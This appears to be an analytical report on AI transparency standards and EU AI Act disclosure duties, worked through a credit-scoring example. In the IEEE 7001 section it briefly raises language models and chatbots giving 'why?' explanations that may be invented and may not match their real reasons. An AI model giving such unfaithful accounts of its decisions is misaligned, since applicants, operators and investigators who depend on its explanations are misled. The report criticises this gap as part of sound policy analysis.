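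| Context: consumer needs | Bank: "Anyone we refuse can ask for a review by a member of staff within 30 days." | Applicant |
| System: precluded uses | Vendor: "Do not use the score to withdraw credit from existing customers." | Bank |
| System: logging and storing | Vendor: "The system keeps the inputs, score and model version for six years." | Auditor, and an applicant who complains |
| Model: features | Vendor: "The model uses 14 features, including debts as a share of income. It does not use postcodes." | Regulator checking for discrimination |
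| Model: functional correctness | Vendor: "In tests on 20,000 past loans, 6% of borrowers who repaid scored below 600. Among those under 25 it was 11%." | Bank and regulator |
| Dataset: provenance | Vendor: "Three mortgage lenders supplied records of loans made from 2015 to 2021." | Bank and regulator |
| Dataset: biases and limitations | Vendor: "The data covers only people who received a loan." | Bank and regulator |

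Some of these entries are more informative when read together. The regulator can see a problem in the higher error rate for people under 25 and a possible cause in the provenance entry, since mortgage lenders have few young customers. The last entry casts doubt on both error rates. If the test loans also came only from people whom lenders had accepted, the vendor doesn't know how often the model underrates the kind of applicant those lenders rejected.

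In the earlier example, a bank quietly used credit scores to cancel customers' overdrafts. The vendor's entry on precluded uses would have exposed this, but only if someone outside the bank had seen both the entry and what the bank was doing.

Only the entry on consumer needs is written mainly for the applicant, and it covers how to challenge the refusal but not the reason for it. This limit applies to the whole approach because the elements describe the system, its model and its data in general. Even a complete set of entries would not show her which of her own details lowered her score.

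Entries also go out of date. The introduction to ISO/IEC 12792 mentions concept drift, a change in the relationship between a model's input and output. After a sharp rise in interest rates, for example, borrowers could start missing payments on a level of debt they used to manage, and the vendor's old test results would then be too optimistic. But the standard doesn't analyse in detail how society and the environment affect a system's performance, and refers readers to other standards for some of these effects. *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, a post by Serwano, a consulting manager at the British standards body BSI, mentioned the same omission in the draft and called the standard a starting point for further work. The bank or vendor could choose to report drift under the heading for measurements taken while the system runs.

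### The organisation inside the system

ISO/IEC 22989 distinguishes the transparency of an organisation from that of a system. ISO/IEC 12792 places governance, management systems, risk management and quality management under the system level, in clause 8.3, and has a separate heading for "organizational disclosures" in the environmental part of the context level.

Clause 5.4 gives a reason for this. The standard is mainly about transparency as a property of systems, and it covers an organisation's transparency only where how the organisation works affects the system at some stage of its life cycle. This is sensible for the vendor, because a reader who wants to know whether the error rates are reliable will also want to know who checked them.

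The list is harder to apply to the bank. Its policy on overriding scores could go under governance, human factors or consumer needs, and two banks might reasonably choose different categories. Its decision to automate lending to close branches might not appear at all, because that decision explains why the bank has the system but doesn't obviously affect how the system works. The applicant could still have good reason to ask about it.

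An assessor who uses the list should therefore score the two kinds of transparency separately. Otherwise a vendor could score well on "system transparency" by describing its committees at length while disclosing little about the system.

### Comparable documents without a minimum

A shared list makes documents easier to compare. If two vendors both fill in "data biases and limitations", the bank can put the entries side by side, and if one vendor leaves the heading out, the bank can see the gap. Rania Wazir, the standard's project editor, described a similar use at a webinar the month before the workshop. AI Standards Hub reports that she presented a common language as a way for stakeholders to work together and as a foundation for later standards that would go further.

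However, vendors can use the same headings and still report different measures. Under functional correctness, one vendor might report that its model underrates 6% of reliable borrowers, and another that its model is right 94% of the time. These figures aren't equivalent. If 95 out of 100 borrowers repay, approving everybody would be right 95% of the time, so the second vendor's model could be worse than using no model.

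The standard has no general minimum that would prevent this. Its overview describes the elements in all four levels as "useful to consider in at least some cases" and adds that they do not necessarily apply to every system, so it seems unlikely that a later clause makes any element compulsory for everyone. The table of contents lists no clause on conformity, and the overview sets no number of elements, level of detail or acceptable error rate.

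The standard's wording also suggests that disclosure is optional. All four parts of the taxonomy "can be considered" for a given system. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, explains that "shall" marks a requirement in ISO/IEC documents and "should" a recommendation, while "can" only states that something is possible. A vendor could fill in its product's name and intended purpose, leave out the rest, and accurately state that it had used ISO/IEC 12792. If the bank wants more, it has to name those elements in its contract.

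An early proposal, reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC DIS 12792*, would have brought the standard closer to a minimum set of disclosures. It suggested annexes with forms for particular stakeholders, each containing a subset of the elements, and compared them to company documentation formats such as Google's Model Cards, IBM's FactSheets and Microsoft's Transparency Notes. A form for loan applicants would at least have shown which elements the committee thought applicants needed. The published standard instead has a one-page annex with examples of templates and a longer one with examples of stakeholder roles, and neither sets requirements because both are informative.

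The NIST draft is an example of a list with a minimum. It marks each field as required, recommended or optional, sometimes depending on the circumstances, and specifies what a document must contain before anyone can claim that it conforms. NIST plans to submit the final version to the US committee that takes part in SC 42, so it could eventually become an ISO/IEC standard too.

The standard's basic templates require very little. They have seven main fields for datasets and eight for models, but the only required field in each is the one that identifies the dataset or model. The standard also has a more detailed default profile, under which the credit-scoring vendor would have to describe what its repayment data contains, how the dataset was built, what period it covers and what personal information it includes. The vendor would also have to report how it checked that the data suited its purpose.

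For the model, however, the profile only recommends reporting evaluation results, and performance figures broken down by group are optional. The vendor could therefore leave out the error rate for borrowers under 25 and still validly claim to conform. Documents "should" contain factual, evidence-based information, so accuracy is also only a recommendation.

Amironesei and Dunietz also exclude whole AI systems from the draft, because NIST considers documentation practices at that level less mature. The draft has a field for uses that don't suit the model, but it doesn't cover how the complete scoring system logs decisions or how loan officers work with it. ISO/IEC 12792 covers more of what matters in the loan case, although the NIST draft is firmer about the part it covers.

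### Reasons to leave information out

Clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 12792 sets out constraints on disclosure, some of which concern information that an organisation has but shouldn't release. For example, publishing proprietary source code is not appropriate, a contract may forbid naming a dataset's funder, and revealing data labellers' pay could invade their privacy.

In other cases, there is nothing to disclose. Volunteers may have created a dataset without any funding. The developer of a new kind of system may have no similar system to compare it with, and a heading about varieties of language may not apply to a system that analyses images. Diversity may also not be relevant if a dataset is meant to represent one group, such as elderly women with a speech disorder.

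All of these are reasonable, but a reader who finds a heading missing can't tell which reason applies. If the vendor has no entry on data provenance, its contracts with the lenders may forbid it to name them, or it may have bought the records from a broker and not know where they came from. The second should worry the bank much more. Unlike California's SB 53, clause 5.3 doesn't require anyone to mark or explain an omission.

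An organisation can also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each element and "define the appropriate level of transparency" for its own use case. It can consider whether a disclosure would do individuals or society more harm than good, and whether it would break a law or a contract. The clause doesn't limit the drawbacks to those affecting other people, so the vendor could count its own embarrassment at disclosing a high error rate.

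The draft that national bodies voted on between April and July 2024 had no separate clause on constraints. The final draft, which went to a vote in June and July 2025, added one, along with a clause on transparency objectives and goals. The bank could cite those goals to argue that an omission defeats the purpose of the document, but the vendor still decides first what to leave out.

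## Transparency as levels that can be tested: IEEE 7001

The IEEE 7001 standard sets thresholds for the transparency of autonomous systems. An assessor scores a system from 0 to 5 for each of five stakeholder groups, and the system scores above 0 only if a particular feature, document or record exists. ISO/IEC 12792, by contrast, sets no minimum, so a vendor can follow it and disclose almost nothing.

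IEEE's board approved the text in December 2021, five years after authorising the project, and the standard came out the following March (IEEE, 2022). The standard is free, unlike ISO/IEC 12792. The paper *IEEE P7001* describes the draft. Its authors were members of the drafting group, including the chair, Alan Winfield, who was lead author. The paper is therefore good evidence of what the drafters intended, but not an independent assessment of the standard.

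In the standard, an "autonomous system" is any system, not only a robot, that can make decisions itself in response to input, with more or less human oversight. *IEEE P7001* gives loan recommendation systems as one example, so the bank's scoring system falls under the standard even if a loan officer can override it.

### Truthful, relevant and meaningful

An August 2021 draft of IEEE 7001 defines transparency as a "transfer of information" from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be truthful, "relevant to the causes of some action, decision, or behavior", and given "at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes this definition and reports that the published version made no significant changes to the parts studied.

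IEEE 7001 requires information to be transferred, not just made available as in ISO/IEC 22989, so an unread manual on a customer portal would not be enough. Its definition also allows people to supply the information, and its "designers" include organisations that buy and operate a system. The bank is therefore a designer, and can't refer every question to the vendor on the grounds that it only uses the product.

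The draft in *IEEE P7001* used "honest" where the later text uses "truthful". In ordinary English, a vendor who sincerely reports a wrong error rate is honest but not truthful. The drafters had already explained that "honest" ruled out both false and deceptive information, so the new word mainly made the text match their intention. A note in the later draft adds that information can be technically true and still mislead through its framing. The note would apply if the vendor advertised that its system passes 94% of reliable borrowers but put the much worse figure for people under 25 in an appendix. ISO/IEC 12792, published more than three years later, has no such condition in its definition.

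The definition is narrower than the ISO/IEC list because it covers only information relevant to causes. It includes the applicant's debts, which helped cause her refusal, but not the energy use of the vendor's data centre. But the standard doesn't apply this condition strictly. Documents such as a quality management certificate count towards some of its levels, even though they are only distantly related to the cause of any particular decision.

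IEEE 7001 treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use, because whether information is meaningful depends on who receives it. According to *IEEE P7001*, the drafters wanted a workable definition that stayed close to existing research and suited a standard with several audiences. ISO/IEC 22989 instead ties explainability to the factors behind a result. A plain-language guide to how credit scoring works in general would therefore contribute to explainability under the IEEE definition, but it wouldn't give an applicant the factors behind her own score.

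### Five audiences

The standard has separate scales for two non-expert groups and three expert ones:

- **End users** need a simple way to find out what the system is doing and why.
- **The wider public and bystanders** need to know that they are dealing with a machine. At level 1, the system must be hard to mistake for anything else and must identify itself at the start of an interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects.
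- **Safety certifiers** need evidence that the system works correctly and suits its purpose. Higher levels may require source code, the materials to repeat the tests, and details of the training data.
- **Incident and accident investigators** need a record of what led up to a failure, ideally including the system's internal decisions.
- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** draw on the information available to the other groups, and on evidence about how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

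In the loan case, a financial regulator could be a certifier before the system goes live and an investigator after a complaint. The applicant is an end user, and a credit-scoring scenario in an annex to the standard, which Schor and colleagues reproduce, classifies loan applicants the same way. The loan officer is also an end user, because the definition covers both people who interact with a system briefly and those who use it daily. A single score for end users could hide that the officer received interactive training and the applicant received nothing.

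Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, doubt that the stakeholder groups are so distinct. They cite interviews in which people sometimes considered a system from the standpoint of a role other than their own. For example, a loan officer who suspects a fault may want the same information as an investigator. Their proposed scoresheet doesn't sort its questions by stakeholder.

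### Levels for end users

*IEEE P7001* gives a shortened version of the user levels for robots. The later draft quoted in *Mind The Gap* phrases them to apply to any system and defines level 5, which *IEEE P7001* had left undefined. The loan examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Draft, for robots | Later wording, for any system | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency | A bare refusal |
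| 1 | A user manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation | A web page on how debts and income affect scores |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material | A practice tool with imaginary borrowers |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the most recent activity | A button that shows why her score was low |
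| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the activity in a given situation | A form that shows her score for a smaller loan |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Guidance that changes as she fills in her application |

These levels are not cumulative. A vendor can offer the practice tool without the web page, so a system that scores 2 may lack the level 1 information. At each level, the assessor checks whether the required property is demonstrably present.

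The drafters meant level 1 to describe what well-designed systems already had at the time, and the higher levels to go beyond normal practice. In 2021 they considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made it easy to produce an answer to "why?", but the answer may not be the real reason. Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for a city visit and explain its recommendations. ChatGPT handled a range of questions better than they had expected, but they did not know what, if anything, ensured that its explanations matched its actual reasons.

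A chatbot that invents its reasons would fail the definition's truthfulness requirement, but an assessor who only checks for a "why?" function could still award it level 3. Winikoff and colleagues found this gap in the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system, which specifies interactive information and answers to "why?" and "what if?" questions, but not how to check that the answers are correct.

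They suggest adding a test in which the assessor looks for two cases with different outcomes where the explanation for one mentions only features that the other shares. If the bank tells the applicant that it rejected her because of her debts, but it accepted someone with identical debts, the explanation is incomplete.

The applicant may also want to know what she would have to change to get the loan. At level 4 she could try hypotheticals one at a time, but the standard has no level for answering that question directly. Its credit-scoring scenario recommends no more than level 3 for applicants, although in the medical example clinicians can ask "what if?" questions. Applicants might use hypotheticals to game the score, which would be a reason for caution, but hypotheticals would also give honest applicants a practical way to learn what to do next.

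Designers noticed the same omission in a study by Schor and colleagues, who surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them in late 2021. Each interviewee saw one of levels 1 to 3 and one of two scenarios from the standard, on credit scoring or video moderation. Four found the level appropriate, half found it appropriate under certain conditions, and about a third did not find it appropriate.

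Everyone who saw the credit scenario thought the level was incomplete, unrealistic or unsuited to the setting. One said that information without next steps would only frustrate applicants and serve to justify the company's decision. Another imagined a malicious engineer choosing to show the most offensive of several true reasons for a refusal.

The survey also casts doubt on the order of the levels, because a higher score may not always reflect more effort. Half of those who answered rated the interactive training of level 2 difficult to provide, compared with just over a third for the "why?" function of level 3 and slightly more for level 4.

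These are opinions from a small, mostly European sample, and the interviews took place before IEEE published the standard. Schor and colleagues also didn't interview any loan applicants, who might value a plain explanation more than designers expect. The study is stronger evidence that designers would struggle to apply the levels than that the levels would fail users.

### Levels for accident investigators

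The scale for investigators is cumulative, so a system at level 4 also has everything in the levels below. *IEEE P7001* gives these requirements for robots:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, for later playback |
| 2 | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and the outputs that move the robot |
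| 3 | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions, in the same log |
| 5 | Tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log |

The middle levels apply well to lending. A level 2 log would contain the figures the bank entered, the resulting score and the time. A level 3 log would also show the decision to refuse the loan, and a level 4 log would add the factors behind that decision. With only the level 2 log, an investigator could find out whether the bank had mistyped the applicant's income, but not which factors had lowered her score.

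When the drafters wrote level 3, no general standard for robot logs existed. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) offered a first draft of one, modelled on aircraft flight recorders. Information flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

A manufacturer could follow this draft and still not earn level 3, because the field for the robot's decisions and their reasons is optional. Overwriting records may work when investigators hear about an accident the same day, but a loan applicant who complains a year after her refusal needs a record that the bank hasn't erased.

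Winfield and colleagues suggest that a robot could also consult this log to answer a user who asks "why did you just do that?", which would link level 4 for investigators to level 3 for users. They concede that this would break the rule that information flows only one way.

### Assessing a toy and specifying a vacuum cleaner

The standard has two processes. In a System Transparency Assessment, an assessor scores an existing system. In a System Transparency Specification, a designer decides before or during development which levels the system should reach. *IEEE P7001* illustrates each with a fictional product.

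RoboTED is an internet-connected teddy bear with a chatbot, cameras for eyes, and motorised limbs for shuffling and crawling. An earlier ethical risk assessment found that its batteries could overheat, that a child could become addicted to it or believe that it cared about them, and that hackers might break into it. The assessment also found that the bear had no data log, which would make accidents almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the manufacturer has since added a recorder.

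| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| End users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents that explains the risks, and an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| General public | 1 | RoboTED announces that it is a robot when it starts or wakes |
| Certifiers | 2 | A safety certificate under a European standard for electric toys, and descriptions of the system and its validation |
| Investigators | 2 | A log of inputs, commands and outputs |
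| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can consult |

The scores are easy to check, since an assessor can open the manual, switch on the bear and ask for the certificate, but they are a weaker guide to how much anyone would understand. If RoboTED crawled towards a staircase, the log would record what its sensors detected and how its limbs moved, but not why it went that way. The certifiers' score rests partly on a standard for electric toys, which is probably better suited to assessing the batteries than to assessing whether a child might believe the bear loves them.

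RoboTED's score for lawyers also looks incomplete, because its entry mentions only an ethical risk assessment. In the paper's other example, a company reaches level 1 for lawyers with a quality management certificate and level 2 with such an assessment. *IEEE P7001* describes the levels as cumulative for most groups but doesn't specify whether lawyers are among them. If they are, an auditor should also ask the toy's manufacturer for the certificate.

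The other example is a specification for a robot vacuum cleaner that the company nextVac wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. The company visits some of them, drafts its transparency requirements, writes a product specification, and then checks that specification for ethical risks. It repeats the process until the design is feasible and addresses the risks and transparency needs. The resulting targets are levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers.

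nextVac also has to justify not going higher. It doesn't plan to log the reasons for the robot's decisions, which would be level 4 for investigators, because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The credit-scoring vendor couldn't use this argument, since its model learned from thousands of past loans and its reasons are exactly what an investigator would want to know. A bank that wrote a specification of this kind into its purchase contract would make the vendor defend each omission before the sale.

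### 7,775 ways to comply

Under the rule in *IEEE P7001*, a system complies if it reaches at least level 1 for at least one group. If each of the five groups is scored from 0 to 5 by the highest level the system reaches, there are 6<sup>5</sup> = 7,776 possible profiles, and all of them comply except the one with five zeros.

If the bank's loan website tells applicants at the start that they are dealing with an automated system, and nobody could mistake it for a person, the system meets level 1 for the general public. It complies even if the vendor has no manual, test evidence or log, and the bank refuses to explain any decision.

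The drafters acknowledge this problem. They say it is misleading to state only that a system complies, and want the full assessment given instead, with a level for each group. They accept that the bare minimum may be adequate for some limited and harmless uses, and recommend an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a system needs. But the compliance rule doesn't require those levels, so a high-risk system can comply with the same low score as a harmless one.

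A system can comply with the standard without disclosing its logic or limitations, as the loan website does. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of AI governance frameworks, describes the standard as requiring these disclosures so that users can understand and contest decisions. A system could provide them by reaching higher levels, but readers can easily mistake the standard's aims for its minimum.

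A full profile is much more informative, and it allows some comparisons that ISO/IEC's all-or-nothing definitions don't. If one vendor's product scores at least as high as another's for every group and higher for at least one, it is the more transparent product by this measure. Often neither product will meet that condition. One might reach level 3 for applicants and level 1 for investigators, and the other the reverse. Adding up the scores wouldn't show which is more transparent, because the scales don't establish that a "why?" button is worth the same as a log of decisions.

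### Difficulties for the drafters

*IEEE P7001* reports that the working group found some questions hard, including whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but can't understand the behaviour that emerges, as may happen with a neural network. The paper leaves this open. The definition suggests that such a system isn't transparent, since several million parameters are not meaningful to a regulator even if they are true and caused the decision. The certifiers' scale suggests that it could be, because the higher levels involve access to code, data and tests, all of which a vendor could provide for a network that nobody understands. A high score for certifiers may therefore mean only that they can repeat the vendor's tests, even if they can't follow the model's reasoning.

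The group also debated whether a raw log is sufficient or whether the system should put the information in context. An explanation is easier to use, but the system has to interpret its own behaviour to produce one, which can introduce bias or error. In effect, the levels require explanations for users and records for investigators. This is a sensible compromise, provided that someone compares the two. If the applicant's letter attributes the decision mainly to her debts but the log shows that her short credit history mattered more, an investigator with access to both can find the error.

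Explanations can also make people too confident in a model. *IEEE P7001* cites Kaur and colleagues (2020), who found this effect with explanation tools. A loan officer who sees a list of reasons may be less inclined to question the score, so a higher user level could weaken the human check on the system. The scales cannot record this effect because they measure whether a feature is present, not what people do with it.

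Writing for every kind of system caused other difficulties. The drafters couldn't always foresee why a group would want information, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to measure it. They also had to consider whether text, speech, diagrams or alarms would suit each situation, and how to avoid exposing private data or weakening security. RoboTED's explanations, for instance, might reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

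The working group made IEEE 7001 an "umbrella" standard, with more precise versions to follow for fields such as healthcare and vehicles. *IEEE P7001* describes such versions and use on real systems as signs of success. IEEE lists no active projects for the working group, so the group seems unlikely to produce a more detailed version for lending soon.

### Use since publication

No assessment of a real product under IEEE 7001 appears to have been made public in 2025 or 2026. Companies may have assessed their products privately, since they don't have to publish the results. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes the standard, but this shows only that the OECD considers it a relevant tool.

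The closest recent work is a scoresheet by Winikoff and colleagues, who took the idea from IEEE 7001 and designed theirs to complement the standard with more detail on explainability. They applied their scoresheet, not the IEEE scales, to six systems, including ChatGPT, a service robot and a taxi planner. Its questions cover how reliable the explanations are, how well the system works and whether a person has to construct the explanations by hand. So far only Winikoff and colleagues have used it, and they suggest that a bank could try it when specifying a system for loan decisions.

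IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, with criteria on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes IEEE 7001 as complementing the wider initiative behind that programme. If the vendor advertises a CertifAIEd mark, the bank should still ask which IEEE 7001 levels the system meets, because the mark alone won't show whether an applicant can get an explanation or an investigator can get a log.

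## Transparency in the EU AI Act and in public principles

The EU's AI Act uses the word "transparency" for several legal duties but does not define it in its list of definitions. Recital 27 comes closest to a definition, although recitals only explain a law's purpose and create no duties. In AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an unofficial copy of the full text, the recital describes transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability". Under the recital, people should also know when they are dealing with AI, deployers should know what a system can and cannot do, and affected persons should know their rights.

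The Act's articles divide these aims among different companies. The amendments of July 2026 postponed some of the duties and left others alone.

| Article | Who informs whom | What they disclose | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider of a high-risk system informs the deployer | Instructions for use, including accuracy and limitations | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I |
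| 26(11) | The deployer informs people about whom it makes decisions | That it uses an Annex III high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| 50 | Providers and deployers inform people who meet AI or AI-made content | Notices, labels and machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market |
| 53 | The provider of a general-purpose model informs authorities, companies that build on the model, and the public | Technical documentation and a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
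| 86 | The deployer informs a person affected by its decision | An explanation of the decision and the system's role in it | 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably later in practice |

### What the vendor must tell the bank

The European Commission's *Article 13*, in the wording current as of 27 July 2026, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. At a bank that uses a credit-scoring system, a loan officer who sees a score of 580 has to know that it stands for, say, a one in eight chance of missed payments, and that it is less reliable for people with short credit histories. Because the test is whether the bank can interpret and use the score, a neural network that nobody understands could pass if its instructions make those points clear, and a simple points table could fail if the vendor never explains what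 the total means.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and understandable to deployers. This is stricter than the international standards. ISO/IEC 22989 doesn't require information about a system to be understandable, and the definition in ISO/IEC 12792 doesn't require it to be true. If a vendor faithfully copies a wrong error rate from a flawed test into the instructions, they are still incorrect under Article 13.

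For the credit-scoring system, the required contents would include:

- the intended purpose, such as scoring new applications for personal loans
- the accuracy the vendor measured, the metric it used, and known circumstances that could change the result, such as a sharp rise in interest rates
- foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, such as using the scores to cancel existing customers' overdrafts
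- changes to the system that the vendor planned before its first conformity assessment
- the measures for human oversight, including any that help loan officers interpret the score
- where relevant, how the bank can collect, store and read the logs.

Some of the most useful items are required only conditionally. The vendor must report performance for particular groups and describe its training data only "when appropriate", and must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Still, a vendor that knew its system underrated borrowers under 25 twice as often as others would find it hard to justify leaving that figure out, because age discrimination is a fundamental rights matter and the vendor has to disclose foreseeable risks to those rights anyway.

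The instructions are written for the bank, but the applicant may be able to read them too. Under Annex VIII of the Act, providers of most Annex III systems upload their electronic instructions to a public EU database. However, Article 13 only requires the instructions to be comprehensible to deployers such as the bank.

The bank can also become the provider by putting its own name on the scoring system. It then takes over the provider's duties, including supplying the instructions, and needs information that only the vendor has. The 2026 amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union list what the vendor must provide where relevant, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The vendor is exempt only if it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, a condition that a company selling credit scores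 could hardly meet.

Another amendment covers the vendor's suppliers. If the vendor buys an AI model to read payslips, it and the supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Breaches of either duty can now lead to fines.

### Products already on the market

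Many systems could stay outside these rules well after December 2027. If a high-risk system was on the market before the rules took effect, the amended Article 111 applies the Act to its operators only when the system's design later changes significantly. Operators include deployers, so this exemption covers the bank as well as the vendor.

The exception applies to a whole product type. According to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union, once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model also fall within the grace period. If the vendor sells its scoring system to one bank in November 2027, it could sell the unchanged product to another bank in 2029 without instructions that meet Article 13.

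How long this lasts depends on what counts as a significant change in design. A vendor might retrain its model on newer loans, keeping the same features and type of calculation but producing different scores for the same people. It is unclear from the recital whether that counts as a significant change. Vendors have an incentive to argue that it doesn't, and also to leave an ageing model unchanged.

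Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. A government department that scores people for emergency loans would therefore have to follow the rules by then, while a private bank using the same software might not.

### What the bank must tell the applicant

Article 13 gives the applicant no right to an explanation. Under Article 26(11), the bank must tell her that it uses a high-risk AI system to make the decision or help make it. The bank could give this notice in one sentence on the application form.

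Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, as reproduced in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act. If the deployer is a bank, for example, it must explain what part the AI system played in reaching the decision and the main elements of the decision.

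The right applies only if the bank based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal effects or affects her to a similar degree. She must also believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because this last condition depends on her own view, she doesn't have to prove discrimination before she can ask.

It is less clear how much "the main elements of the decision" includes. The bank might reply that she scored 580, that the cut-off is 600 and that a loan officer agreed with the result. This could all be true, but she still wouldn't know whether her debts or a data-entry mistake had lowered the score. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. On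 that view, the bank's reply is inadequate. BEUC campaigned for the right and reads it generously, but its reading has a good basis in the text, since an explanation that leaves her unable to spot an error is hardly "meaningful".

Even a bank that is willing to explain a refusal may be unable to, because Article 86 places the duty on the deployer, while the vendor knows how the model produced the score. Article 13 requires the vendor to make its product transparent, but it ties the required degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. A vendor could argue that it only has to help the bank meet its Section 3 duties. The bank could answer that using a credit score "appropriately" includes being able to explain a refusal. It would be safer for the bank to have the purchase contract require the vendor to provide the explanation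 than to rely on winning this argument.

The applicant may also have rights under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has its own rules on automated decisions. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, notes that people may be entitled to comprehensible information about how an automated decision used their personal data. The GDPR's rules are most useful to the applicant if the software effectively decides alone.

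The starting date of Article 86 is also uncertain. *Article 86*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026, and the amendments did not change it. For high-risk systems, the new dates apply only to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which do not include Article 86. But the postponed provisions include Article 6(2), which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk. An applicant whom the bank refuses today could argue that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that legislators would have said so expressly if they had wanted to delay her right to an explanation. The bank could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so it does not yet owe her one.

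The bank's argument looks stronger, partly because of the exception for older products. Read literally, Article 111 exempts operators of those products from everything in the Act except its list of prohibited practices, so Article 86 would not apply to them. If the bank keeps using an unchanged system that it bought before December 2027, the applicant might have no right to an explanation under the Act even in 2030.

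### Notices and labels

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It aims to let people know when they are dealing with AI or looking at something AI made. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, sets out who has to do what.

Providers must design systems that interact with people to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text. Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition or to systems that categorize them by biometric data. Deployers must also label deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, though the text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

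The credit-scoring system would probably trigger none of these duties, so the bank could comply fully with Article 50 without telling the applicant that it uses AI. The European Commission explains that the duty to disclose an AI interaction covers only systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange in which the AI communicates directly with a person. An online application form only collects data, and a loan officer gives the applicant the score. The vendor also does not have to mark the score as synthetic, because short sequences of numbers are exempt.

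Article 50 would cover other tools at the same bank. If applicants could discuss their loans with a chatbot, the chatbot's provider would have to make sure that they learned at the start of the first interaction that it was AI. If the bank analysed applicants' emotions during video interviews, it would have to tell them that the system was operating, but Article 50 would not require it to say why. If the bank published an AI-written article about the politics of household debt, it would have to label the article unless an editor had examined its substance and not just corrected the spelling.

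The Commission published guidelines on these transparency obligations on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before Article 50 took effect. Their legal status was provisional at first. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the guidelines would be formally adopted once every language version was ready, and would apply only from then. The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted but gives no separate date for formal adoption. When last updated, on 5 November, the page listed all of the EU's 24 official languages except Romanian. The duties in Article 50 bind companies whether or not the guidelines have been formally adopted.

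A voluntary code of practice covers the marking and labelling duties in more detail. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed it as adequate. Companies that sign can rely on it to show that they comply, and the Commission warns that others may receive more requests for information. The code doesn't cover the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, so providers choose their own measures for that, taking the guidelines into account.

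Providers of generative systems that were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Documentation of general-purpose models

Article 53 covers general-purpose AI models rather than complete systems. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies often build it into their products. The credit-scoring model has only one task, so the article does not cover it. But if the vendor uses a language model to read payslips, the developer of that model must give the vendor information about it.

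EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, summarises the documents the developer must prepare for different readers. Annex XI covers technical documentation, which the developer gives to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and to national authorities if they ask. It includes the training process, the computing power used and the energy consumed. Annex XII covers the information the developer gives to companies that integrate the model, such as its intended tasks, acceptable uses, and input formats and maximum input size. This information must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The public gets only a summary of the content used for training.

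Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documents for authorities and integrators if they publish the model's parameters and certain other information, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They still have to publish the training summary.

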